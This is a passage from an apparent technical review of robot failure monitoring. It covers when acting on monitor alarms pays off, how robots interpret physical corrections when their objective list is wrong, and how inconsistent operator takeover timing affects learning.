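In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable with at least one of the two responses. Thirteen were recoverable with either one, and for these the last recoverable moment was typically 40 steps later with the script. So an alarm at step 60 might be too late for a robot that can only continue, but early enough for one that can back away and try again. For the other 32 failures, neither response reached the 50% threshold at any saved moment, so even a perfect early alarm would have helped only if the robot had some other response.

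The script made the weakened policies perform worse. This is probably because their errors were random, so the robot often succeeded if it carried on, while the script used up time and made it let go of objects it was holding properly.

Whether a robot can recover also depends on which policy takes over. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected simulated states in which one of four policies had gone off course, then had six policies try to finish the task from those states. The original policy recovered in 15 to 20% of attempts, while the best of the other policies recovered in 58 to 70%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers chose states from which the original policy had failed and picked the best alternative after seeing the results. Still, another policy can fairly easily recover from some states in which the original gets stuck.

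When the response to an alarm is simple, such as an emergency stop, researchers can find the last useful moment for it by testing on a real robot. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied an arm that carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. When the box fell off, they repeated the movement and applied the emergency stop halfway to the time of the fall. If the box stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They kept halving the interval until they found the last moment at which stopping still saved the box. They counted any later alarm as an error, even if the box did fall.

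This search assumes that if stopping works at one moment, it also works at every earlier one. This seems reasonable for a box on a tray, but it does not always hold for other responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues retested 20 failures with more branches and found that, in eight of them, the scripted recovery became less likely to succeed and then more likely again. For example, backing away may work before the robot grasps an object and after it drops the object, but not while the object is halfway to the plate.

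### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even an alarm that comes in time may not be worth acting on. To compare losses, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used one reset as the unit. They assumed that the robot keeps trying until it completes the task, and that every failed attempt ends in a reset whether or not anyone stops it early. The table defines the symbols and gives invented example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
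|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail if nobody intervenes | 0.1 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.9 |
| c | Cost of one time step, in resets | 0.001 |
| Tf | Average length of a detected failure if nobody stops it, in steps | 220 |
| td | Average step at which the monitor detects a failure | 100 |
| tfa | Average step at which a false alarm comes | 60 |
| Ts | Average length that the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 110 |
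| C | Average cost of completing one task if nobody acts on alarms | 0.246 |

C includes the successful attempt and any failed ones before it. There are on average p/(1 − p) failures for every success, and each costs its running time plus a reset. If falsely stopped attempts are as long as other successful ones, then

C = c × Ts + [p/(1 − p)] × (1 + c × Tf) = 0.11 + (1/9) × 1.22 = 0.246.

Stopping a failing attempt early saves c × (Tf − td), which is only the remaining running time, because the robot needs a reset either way. A false alarm costs much more. The robot has already spent c × tfa, someone pays 1 for the reset, and the task still has to be completed, at an average cost of C. Without the alarm, the attempt would have cost c × Ts in total. The extra cost is therefore D + C, where

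D = 1 + c × (tfa − Ts).

Out of all attempts, a share p × d are detected failures and a share (1 − p) × f are false alarms, where f is the false-alarm rate. The savings equal the extra costs when

p × d × c × (Tf − td) = (1 − p) × f × (D + C).

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate,

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c × (Tf − td) / (D + C).

Below this rate, stopping on alarms is cheaper than ignoring them. Above it, ignoring them is cheaper.

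In the example, 1,000 attempts include 100 failures, of which the monitor detects 90. Each detection saves 120 steps, equivalent to 0.12 resets, for a total saving of 10.8 resets. Each false alarm uses up 0.95 + 0.246 = 1.196 resets, so the saving offsets only nine false alarms. Nine false alarms in 900 successful attempts give an f* of about 1.0%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common target for monitors, false alarms would use up far more resets than the detections saved.

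### Real monitors under the cost test

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the penalty per time step so that a typical successful rollout incurred a tenth of the penalty for a reset. On the LIBERO-Plus tasks, they found that alarms from an ideal detector, which recognised every failure at the first step, were worth acting on only up to a false-alarm rate of 2.0 to 3.3%.

Real monitors need a lower false-alarm rate to be worth acting on, because they miss some failures and detect others late. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, it detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133, so acting on its alarms would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The researchers had set its threshold for a rate of 5%, but on new rollouts the rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the average cost of a completed task from 0.297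 to 0.381 resets, an increase of 28%.

Acting on other monitors' alarms did more harm than good for different reasons. A version of SAFE, the classifier that reads a VLA's hidden states, ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. A monitor that measured disagreement among π0.5's sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but it still added an estimated 0.02 resets per task because, unlike the ideal detector, it did not detect every failure immediately.

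The monitors looked much better on the usual measures than on the cost test. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made 15 comparisons of real monitors, using five measures of detection and timing. Three were versions of AUROC. The fourth was AUCPDT, a score from *VLA-FAIL* (2026) that accounts for both a monitor's errors and how early it detects failures. The fifth was the share of alarms that came before the last recoverable moment. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts on these measures, but in none of the 15 on the cost test. Several measures used the same rollouts, so the 75 verdicts are not independent.

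Some of the high AUROC scores reflected elapsed time more than signs of failure, because every failure was a timeout and longer rollouts were therefore more likely to be failures. The same could have happened in SAFE's tests on LIBERO. When the researchers scored only an early part of each rollout, the hand-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64. A timer that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per task, far fewer than the hand-movement monitor added and too few to distinguish from ignoring alarms.

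Monitors are more useful when failures are common. The SAFE-style monitor saved resets in three of six evaluations with the weakened policies. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, with a policy that failed in 34% of rollouts. These savings are not included in the count of 15, for which the researchers used more cautious confidence intervals.

They also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm on new rollouts.

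### When failures do harm

All of these results depend on the assumption that a failure only wastes time. That is reasonable for a simulated arm that runs out of time, but not for a robot that might scald someone with hot coffee.

Suppose each failure in the worked example also does harm equivalent to 5 resets, and detecting the failure always prevents that harm. This illustration goes beyond RESCUE, whose cost model includes no damage. Detecting a failure now saves 5.12 resets instead of 0.12. A false alarm is also worse, because the robot has to make a new attempt that may fail and do harm. This raises C to 0.11 + (1/9) × 6.22 = 0.80.

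| | Failure wastes time only | Failure also does harm worth 5 resets |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by each detected failure | 0.12 resets | 5.12 resets |
| Cost of completing a task without alarms (C) | 0.246 resets | 0.80 resets |
| Cost of each false alarm (D + C) | 1.196 resets | 1.75 resets |
| Affordable false alarms per 900 successes | 9 | 263 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 29% |

With the same detection rate and timing, the monitor can now raise up to 29 times as many false alarms before acting on its alarms stops being worthwhile. As the harm grows, the break-even rate rises towards the detection rate, which is 90% in this example. When failures are very harmful, acting on alarms is therefore worthwhile with almost any monitor that flags a larger share of failures than of successes.

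The real monitors would be worth acting on if each failure did even a modest amount of harm. By the same calculation with RESCUE's figures, the hand-movement monitor would break even if each failure did harm equivalent to about 0.6 resets with OpenVLA-OFT, or 1.4 with π0.5. RESCUE is therefore evidence against stopping and resetting a robot on every alarm when only time is at stake, but not against monitors that prevent injuries. Suppressing emergency braking in a test vehicle to avoid needless stops is much harder to justify, since hitting a pedestrian does far more harm than a few wasted trips.

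The 29% break-even rate holds only if every detection comes early enough to prevent the harm. If only half of them do, the rate falls to 15%. The last useful moment therefore matters even more for dangerous failures. Gupta and colleagues suggest triggering an emergency stop according to how long or how often a robot stays in a risky state. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it also uses up time in which a stop could still help.

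The formula also leaves out the trust that operators lose when a monitor is usually wrong. If they then ignore half of the real alarms, the effective detection rate is half the monitor's own rate.

### Cheaper responses and cheaper resets

A response with less overhead than a reset can also make alarms worth acting on. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the scripted recovery instead, the overhead of acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. On the LIBERO-Plus tasks, this was still not enough to show a clear benefit.

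Shangguan and colleagues slowed the arm down as the estimated risk rose. In one example, the arm would have dropped the box 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the slowdown, it delivered the box in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A needless delay of a tenth of a second does little damage, so many more false alarms are tolerable when an alarm slows the arm than when it triggers a reset.

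Even a cheap response can spoil an attempt that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple rule for this, based on tests with software agents. The recovery rate is the share of failing attempts that the response saves, and the disruption rate is the share of successful attempts that it spoils. The response raises the overall success rate only if

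failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

Acting on a failure predictor's warnings lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, even though the predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervening saved 12% of the attempts that would have failed and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded, so it could help only if more than 82% of attempts would fail without it. About 89% would have failed, and the success rate rose slightly.

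The rule gives a more favourable result for CheckVLA, the monitor that makes a VLA replan its remaining actions. Liu and colleagues report that replanning raised the success rate in ordinary simulated runs from 61.4% to 68.9%, but caused failure in 2.7% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures imply that it saved about 24% of failing runs. Replanning would then help, by Vasudev's rule, whenever more than about 10% of runs would fail without it, and in this test 38.6% did. The rule is based only on successes, so it leaves out the extra computing and time that replanning takes.

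Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on the cost of a reset. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested reset costs from two to twenty times that of a typical successful rollout, and the hand-movement monitor lost money with OpenVLA-OFT at all of them. Resets can cost much less. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, timed a small real arm that moved a cube between a table and a tray. When the robot asked for help, a reset took 8.8 seconds, compared with 23.8 seconds for a typical successful placement. If a second of the person's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's, a reset there costs 0.37 times as much as a successful attempt. Using that cost in the formula, with OpenVLA-OFT's other figures unchanged, raises the break-even false-alarm rate from 1.0% to about 10%, so the monitor's rate of 7.25% would be acceptable.

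Even a quick reset is worthwhile only if it helps the robot succeed. Telrandhe and Sharma tried a rule that called a person after two failures in a row. The robot needed 57 seconds per success with the rule and 50 without it, but with only five sessions, that difference could easily be chance. There was little room for the rule to help, because placements straight after a failure succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as placements in general. The 8.8-second figure also applies only if a person is standing nearby. If the owner has to come home from work to put the cube back, the burden may far exceed even the highest reset penalty in RESCUE.

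## Physical corrections that the robot cannot explain

Pushing a robot is often an easier way to correct a deviation than resetting it. A person standing beside the robot can move its arm onto a better path while the robot keeps control of the task. The push can also reveal that the robot's objective is wrong, because the person knows what they want. But the robot can interpret the push only in terms of the objectives it already considers possible.

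*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that carries a cup too high. Its owner pushes the arm down to bring the cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things that people might care about does not include height above the table. Earlier methods assumed that something on the list must explain each push, so the robot could replace one wrong objective with another, such as avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate how well anything on its list explains the push, which they call situational confidence.

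### A model of how people push

The robot gives every possible motion a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the speed of the arm and its distance from the laptop. The weights, written θ, represent the objective. A person with objective θ will usually choose an input *u* that leads to a low cost C(*u*, θ), but not always the best one. The model makes the probability of each input proportional to exp(−β × cost), so

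P(*u* | θ, β) = exp(−β × C(*u*, θ)) / Σ exp(−β × C(*u′*, θ)),

where the sum covers every input *u′* that the person could have given. If β is 0, all inputs are equally likely and the push says nothing about the objective. If β is very large, the person almost always chooses the input with the lowest cost.

Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown and update both together:

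new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(*u* | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β).

Doubling all the weights in θ and halving β would leave every probability unchanged. The method therefore fixes the overall size of θ so that values of β can be compared across objectives.

### A downward push and a left push

Suppose the robot considers two objectives. Objective one is to keep the cup away from a laptop, which is on the table to the right. Objective two is to take the shortest path. The person can leave the arm alone, push it left or push it down. The invented costs are 1, 0 and 2 under objective one, and 0, 1 and 2 under objective two. The robot also considers two values of β, 3 for a reliable person and 0.1 for a nearly random one. The model then gives these probabilities for each input:

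| Objective and β | No push | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, β = 3 | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.2% |
| One, β = 0.1 | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Two, β = 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Two, β = 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

If all four rows are equally probable at first, the robot finds each row's new probability by dividing its entry for the observed input by the column total. After a left push, objective one has a probability of (95.0 + 36.7)/169.6, or about 78%. The high β becomes slightly more likely than the low one, at 59%, because a reliable person with objective one would probably have pushed left.

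After a downward push, the two objectives remain at 50% each, but the low β now has a probability of about 99%. Neither objective gives a reliable person a reason to push down, so in the model the push is plausible only if the person is acting nearly at random.

A robot that tracked only θ, with β fixed at 3, would also be at 50/50 after the downward push. But it was at 50/50 before anyone touched it, so it cannot tell from this belief whether it lacks evidence or has evidence against both objectives. The probabilities of the listed objectives must add up to 100%, even if all of them are wrong.

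The result can also be worse than 50/50. Suppose the downward push has a cost of 3 instead of 2 under objective two. With β fixed at 3, the robot becomes 95% sure of objective one, although the push had only a 0.2% chance under that objective. When the robot also infers β, the probability of objective one rises to only 52%, and the probability of the low β is again above 99%.

The robot can therefore use situational confidence to monitor for wrong objectives, raising an alarm if the most probable β is below a threshold for every objective on its list. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could then stop and ask for clarification. A robot doing a task near a person could ignore the push and carry on, but this is risky if, for example, the person was pushing the gripper away from a half-full cup of coffee.

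### Twelve people demonstrate with a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a seven-joint arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf down to a table, across a laptop. The three features on the robot's list were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They could not sum over every possible path, so they used a sample of 1,500 paths.

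| Instruction to the person | On the robot's list? | Inference from single demonstrations | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Right objective with high confidence in 10 of 12 | Right objective, fairly high confidence |
| Keep away from your own body | No | No clear objective, low confidence | No clear objective, low confidence |
| Keep away from your own body, from another starting position | No | For some, the laptop objective with high confidence | Slight preference for the laptop objective, low confidence |
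| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several objectives plausible | Right objective, reasonably high confidence |

The first two cases went as intended. In the third, some people's paths stayed well clear of their bodies and also happened to stay well clear of the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong objective. It can make this mistake when a person's real concern is missing from the list but correlates with something on it.

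The fourth case produced the opposite error. The robot's cost added up the distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural. The robot classed their corrections as noisy, even though they weren't clumsy and distance from the table was on its list of features.

### Learning less from an unexplained push

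Inferring β and θ together is too slow while a robot is moving, so Bobu and colleagues devised a faster estimate for corrections. It compares the person's push *u* with the smallest push *v* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = *k* / [2λ × (‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖²)],

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how strongly the model expects people to avoid effort. Suppose the robot does know about height above the table, and only the downward part of a push affects it. If a person pushes with 5 units of force downwards and 1 sideways, then ‖*u*‖² = 26, ‖*v*‖² = 25 and the difference is 1. If they push with 1 unit downwards and 5 sideways, the difference is 26 − 1 = 25. The second push gives a β that is 25 times smaller, which suggests that the person had something other than height in mind.

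The robot converts β into *q*, the probability that something on its list explains the push, and updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − α × *q* × (features after the push − features before it),

where α sets the speed of learning. With *q* = 1, this is the standard method, which learns fully from every push. With *q* = 0, the push leaves the weights alone.

To calibrate the conversion, the researchers recruited 12 more people and asked them to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then recomputed β with the relevant feature on or off the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher on average when the feature was on the list. But the values for explained pushes varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others. The difference in averages does not show how often a threshold would detect an unexplained push or raise a false alarm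 on an explained one.

A third group of 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and mostly with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm while it learned. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Every participant did all four tasks with both the standard method and the new one, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the faulty path and the desired one beforehand so that everyone would teach the same objective.

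When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path than the standard method did. The robot's weights also travelled a shorter distance during learning, a sign that they swung back and forth less. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. This is encouraging, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest disadvantage of the new method.

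In a survey, participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method, including less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method protects what the robot already does correctly but cannot teach it about a feature it lacks. If height is missing from the robot's list of features, the robot will still plan to carry the cup too high, however often the owner pushes it down.

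### A clumsy person or a missing objective?

The main objection to situational confidence is that a clumsy person also produces a low β. Someone new to the arm may push it in an awkward direction, and that push will look inefficient for every objective on the list, including the one they have in mind. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an objective missing from the list from a faulty model of how people behave.

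The difference between a clumsy push and a missing objective matters little if the robot only has to decide whether to learn from one push, but it matters more for what the robot does next. If the person is clumsy, further pushes should gradually reveal the objective, so the robot should keep learning from them. If the objective is missing, the robot needs to learn a new feature. A robot that mistakes a missing objective for clumsiness could keep ignoring a person who is trying to protect their coffee, while one that makes the opposite mistake will ask to be taught something it already knows.

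In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) describe a problem they consider more fundamental, which is that the robot can explain the person's input with the wrong feature. Its confidence is then high, so it raises no alarm, as with the demonstrations that happened to avoid the laptop. Adding features to the robot's list makes gaps rarer but harder to detect, because the robot has more ways to explain any given push and is more likely to settle on a wrong one.

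Many current policies, such as VLAs, have no list of objectives and do not compute a cost for each one, so there is nothing for θ to represent. For neural networks, Bobu and Peng describe training several identical networks and treating disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This is another novelty score, and it would probably not distinguish a harmless green towel from a misunderstood instruction.

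### Collecting more varied input

One reply to the objection is that the robot can wait for more evidence. In the worked example, a nearly random person pushes down about 30% of the time, whatever their objective. The chance that such a person pushes down five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Five consistent downward pushes therefore suggest a purpose that the robot doesn't know about, while scattered pushes suggest noise. The robot would need to check for this pattern separately, because β falls in both cases. A person who always leans on the arm and presses it down by accident could mislead the check.

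The demonstration studies partly support this reply. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot recovered the table objective that single demonstrations had left unclear, and it lost most of its false confidence about the laptop. But a robot in use may receive only one or two pushes before it has to act. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues consider collecting extra data impractical for robots that must detect the problem in real time.

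More input also helps only if it is varied. If every push moves the arm away from both the owner and the laptop, even a hundred pushes will not show which one matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that people should sometimes move the objects instead of the robot. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Its speed, posture and path length stay the same, so they cannot explain why the motion became acceptable.

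Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered from examples in which the arm moved, but one learned something close to the right rule from examples in which the laptop moved. That model relied on hand-built descriptions of each object's type, properties and position relative to the gripper. Two models that learned such relations themselves marked too wide an area as forbidden. The researchers generated all the examples, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would choose such informative edits.

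### Is the feature missing or badly learned?

The robot may also have learned a feature badly. If a laptop always stood in the same place while the robot was learning to avoid it, the robot may have learned to avoid that part of the table instead. When the laptop moves, the robot passes over it and cannot explain the owner's push. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) offers a test for badly learned features.

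In the example by Lourenço and colleagues, a simulated arm had learned one feature for a laptop and one for a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero before and after a push on the arm, so neither could explain the push. When confidence is low, the robot shifts its original and corrected paths to where the laptop used to be and recomputes its confidence for each feature separately. After the shift, the push reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot inferred that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.

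If none of the robot's features explains the shifted push, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature and asks the person to teach it that feature. The table shows the test applied to three causes of low confidence.

| Cause of the unexplained push | Confidence after shifting the paths | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop moved and its feature did not | High for the laptop feature | Badly learned feature (correct) |
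| The robot has no feature for the person's concern | Low for all features | Missing feature (correct) |
| The person pushed clumsily | Probably low for all features | Missing feature (wrong) |

The test therefore separates two kinds of fault in the robot's knowledge but does not answer the objection about clumsy people. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell a missing feature from a wrong model of human behaviour. Their method also assumes that each push concerns only one feature. If the robot doesn't know which object has moved, it has to try several shifts, and each one makes it more likely that a clumsy push will match a feature by accident.

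The evidence is also limited to worked cases with two objects, in which a person used a cursor to push a simulated arm. These cases show that the calculation can work, but not how often the diagnosis would be right with real users. The distinction still seems worth making, because a robot that learned a new feature every time a laptop moved would accumulate near-duplicates. Lourenço and colleagues warn that these could later lead it to learn false connections.

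### Asking the person

The most direct way to find out what a push meant is to ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, apply this idea to a related problem, ambiguous demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot several times how to carry coffee across a table. The cup's tilt hardly varies, but its distance from a laptop ranges from 10 to 50 cm. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

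Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it. The probability of a demonstration then depends only on each feature's attention multiplied by its weight. An attention of 3 with a weight of 0 gives the same product as an attention of 0 with a weight of 1, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person did not care about a feature or did not pay attention to it.

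The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It judges this by comparing their variation with that in simulated runs where a policy either pursued or ignored each feature. A language model helps it focus on features that are likely to matter. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If the person then keeps well clear of the laptop every time, the earlier variation was probably due to inattention.

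Merker and colleagues report that these questions recovered people's objectives better than random questions or further demonstrations alone. In a study with a real arm, people also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which feature was unclear than after only watching the robot. This is the most promising of the three replies because it adds information that the original input lacked.

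However, the robot can ask only about features on its list, so if height above the table is missing, it won't ask about height. It would need to ask a more open question, such as what the person was trying to change, and then have a way to learn from the answer. In one method, FERL, the person guides the arm from places where the new feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network can learn the feature from a few such movements.

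Questions also take up people's time. If the robot asks for a lesson about a new feature after every clumsy push, the owner may stop correcting it, much as operators stop trusting a monitor that raises too many false alarms. A sensible order would be to ask for a second push, then ask what the owner meant, and request a full lesson only if the owner names something new.

The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues suggests giving people tools to detect the mismatch themselves. People know what they want, so they don't have to separate their own intentions from noise. But watching a robot fail rarely shows why it failed, so the tools would have to display what the robot has learned, preferably before anyone uses it.

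### Learning from when people push

More recent methods are designed to extract more information from each correction. *TATIC* (2026) infers from brief pushes both which task the person intends and how the robot should move. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the moment when a person steps in. Their data consist of 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects.

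Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. For the first, they assumed that the corrected motion was better than what the robot had planned to do next. For the second, they assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. They then trained a neural network to score behaviour to fit these comparisons.

In the tests used to choose between models, comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring where the person wanted the object, while those from before it were better for predicting how soon the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds rather than 1.18. A model that combined the two was among the best at both tasks, and its accuracy did not drop significantly with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

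These forecasts cannot yet serve as alarms, because every run in the data ended in a correction. The model only had to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would. In the forecasting test, the model also had the true goal, which a robot with a wrong objective would lack.

Timing could still help with the objection about clumsy people. If a cup has been drifting towards a laptop for two seconds when someone shoves the arm in an odd direction, the timing suggests they were worried about the laptop and pushed badly. If none of the objectives on the robot's list was getting worse at that moment, a missing objective is more likely. The evidence would be imperfect, since people differ in how soon they step in. Wang and Fitzgerald's experiment could not test this idea because the candidate goals were points on a fine grid covering the workspace and always included the true goal.

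## Operator takeovers: how consistent human judgement is

When a person pushes a robot or takes control from it (an intervention), the timing is useful evidence only if people step in at reasonably consistent moments. Engineers often treat the moment of an intervention as a sign that the robot has just done something wrong, and use that timing to train policies and monitors.

To test how consistently people judge when to take over, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, collected 100 videos of failed rollouts by the VLA π0, covering 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over.

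For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. That is only slightly longer than an ordinary human reaction time, so the larger gaps matter more. For one operator, 39% of the times differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

The test produced about 1,000 marks but involved only two people, one of them much less consistent than the other. It shows that these two were inconsistent, but not how common such inconsistency is. Every video showed a failure, so the test could not measure needless takeovers. The operators may also have remembered how a video ended and marked it earlier on later viewings. People supervising a live robot might do worse because they get tired, or better because they have more reason to concentrate.

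### Blaming the wrong action

GAINS is a reinforcement learning method, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The robot receives 10 points for completing the task and loses one point for the step just before a takeover. If the robot takes 10 control steps per second, a spread of 3.3 seconds in takeover timing covers 33 steps. When the gripper closes beside a cup at step 40, a prompt takeover penalises that step, but a takeover 3.3 seconds later penalises step 73, when the arm may be sensibly backing away to try again.

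Reinforcement learning does pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps. GAINS multiplies future rewards and penalties by 0.97 for each step of delay, so the missed grasp at step 40 gets 0.97³³, or about 37%, of the late penalty, while the harmless retreat gets all of it. Further rollouts should correct this if the retreat often leads to success, but they take up the robot's and the operator's time.

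### Learning a range of outcomes

An earlier method, RLIF, learns one average value for each action. GAINS instead trains two networks that each estimate 25 values, from the worst likely outcome to the best. Training penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates for values near the bottom of the range. At the 10% level, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. For values near the top, training penalises underestimates more heavily.

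Suppose a fast push on a box leads to a total reward of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while a slow push always leads to 4. The fast push has the higher average, 4.5 against 4, so a robot that compares only averages will choose it. GAINS instead compares actions by the lowest 50% or 70% of their possible outcomes, depending on the task. With the lowest 50%, the fast push scores −1 and the slow push scores 4, so the robot pushes slowly.

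The range does not show why the outcomes vary, because it widens both when a box slips and when an operator hesitates. GAINS does not separate these two causes.

In the simulated tests, people decided when to take over and a trained program made the corrections. GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a 44% improvement over RLIF. On two easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, a method that imitates good actions did about as well. On real robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and takeovers came late or at the wrong moment.

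It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from coping with inconsistent people. In simulation, GAINS had its clearest lead on arranging boxes and straightening a rope, but Zhang and colleagues had used GAINS to train the programs that supplied corrections for those two tasks. When they removed parts of the method on the box task, the largest drop they reported, 30.7%, came from undoing a change in how training handles large rewards. Removing the preference for safer actions caused a 13.4% drop. A more direct test would compare the method's results with consistent and inconsistent operators.

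### Takeovers as labels for a monitor

Takeovers can also provide the training labels for a monitor. An operator can step in before any damage is done, so the robot can produce an example without failing. Operators can also stop behaviour that no success test covers, such as clearing away a half-full cup of coffee.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built a monitor that learns from operator takeovers. An operator supervises every rollout, and the system labels the moments just before each takeover as failures, the moments during a takeover as a separate class, and the rest as normal. Takeovers have their own class because they usually begin in the same bad position that prompted them, so labelling those moments as normal would give the classifier contradictory examples.

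While the robot works, the monitor combines the policy with a world model, like the one in CheckVLA, to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It alerts the operator if these futures are too unlike the demonstrations, or if the classifier has predicted failure in five of the last ten steps. The operator then watches and takes over if necessary, which provides labels for the next round of training.

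By the third round, the robot and operator together succeeded in 92.5% of attempts to pack coffee pods and 82.9% of attempts to assemble gears, both on a real robot arm. With ThriftyDAgger, which signals the operator for help when several policies disagree or the estimated risk is high, they succeeded in 57.5% and 70.0% of attempts, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the predicted failures matched the operator's judgement. They divided the number of steps that both the monitor and the operator marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Across four tasks, this score ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the best alternative on each task. For scale, two ten-step stretches that share four steps score 4/16, or 0.25.

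An operator's agreement with their own earlier judgement might not be much higher than these scores, low as they look. If the same person marked a ten-step stretch on one viewing and placed it 33 steps later on a second, the two stretches would not overlap. The comparison also favoured the new monitor because each task had only one operator, so the monitor had learned from the person whose judgement it was supposed to match, while the alternatives had not.

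After the first round of training, the operator watches only when the monitor raises an alert. If the monitor misses a developing failure, nobody takes over, and the moments before the failure go into the next training set as normal. The monitor can therefore keep missing the same kind of failure, however many rounds of training follow.

A later system by Feldman and colleagues also relies on the moments when a person stopped the robot. Another, SAFE, avoids the timing problem by labelling whole rollouts.

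Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested how late takeovers affect training, using a simulated car on a busy highway. An older method, EIL, treats the moments before a takeover as bad and the rest as good. After training on delayed takeovers, the EIL car crashed or left the road in every test run. A car trained with HG-DAgger, which only imitates the operator's corrective actions, did so in 85% of runs. Labelling all of the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad did not solve the problem either, probably because many of those steps were safe.

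In LfDI, operators rate how late they took over, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash they could not prevent. The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant operator take over must have been worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter operator allowed to continue. From many such comparisons, LfDI learns a cost for each action without having to identify exactly which step was the mistake.

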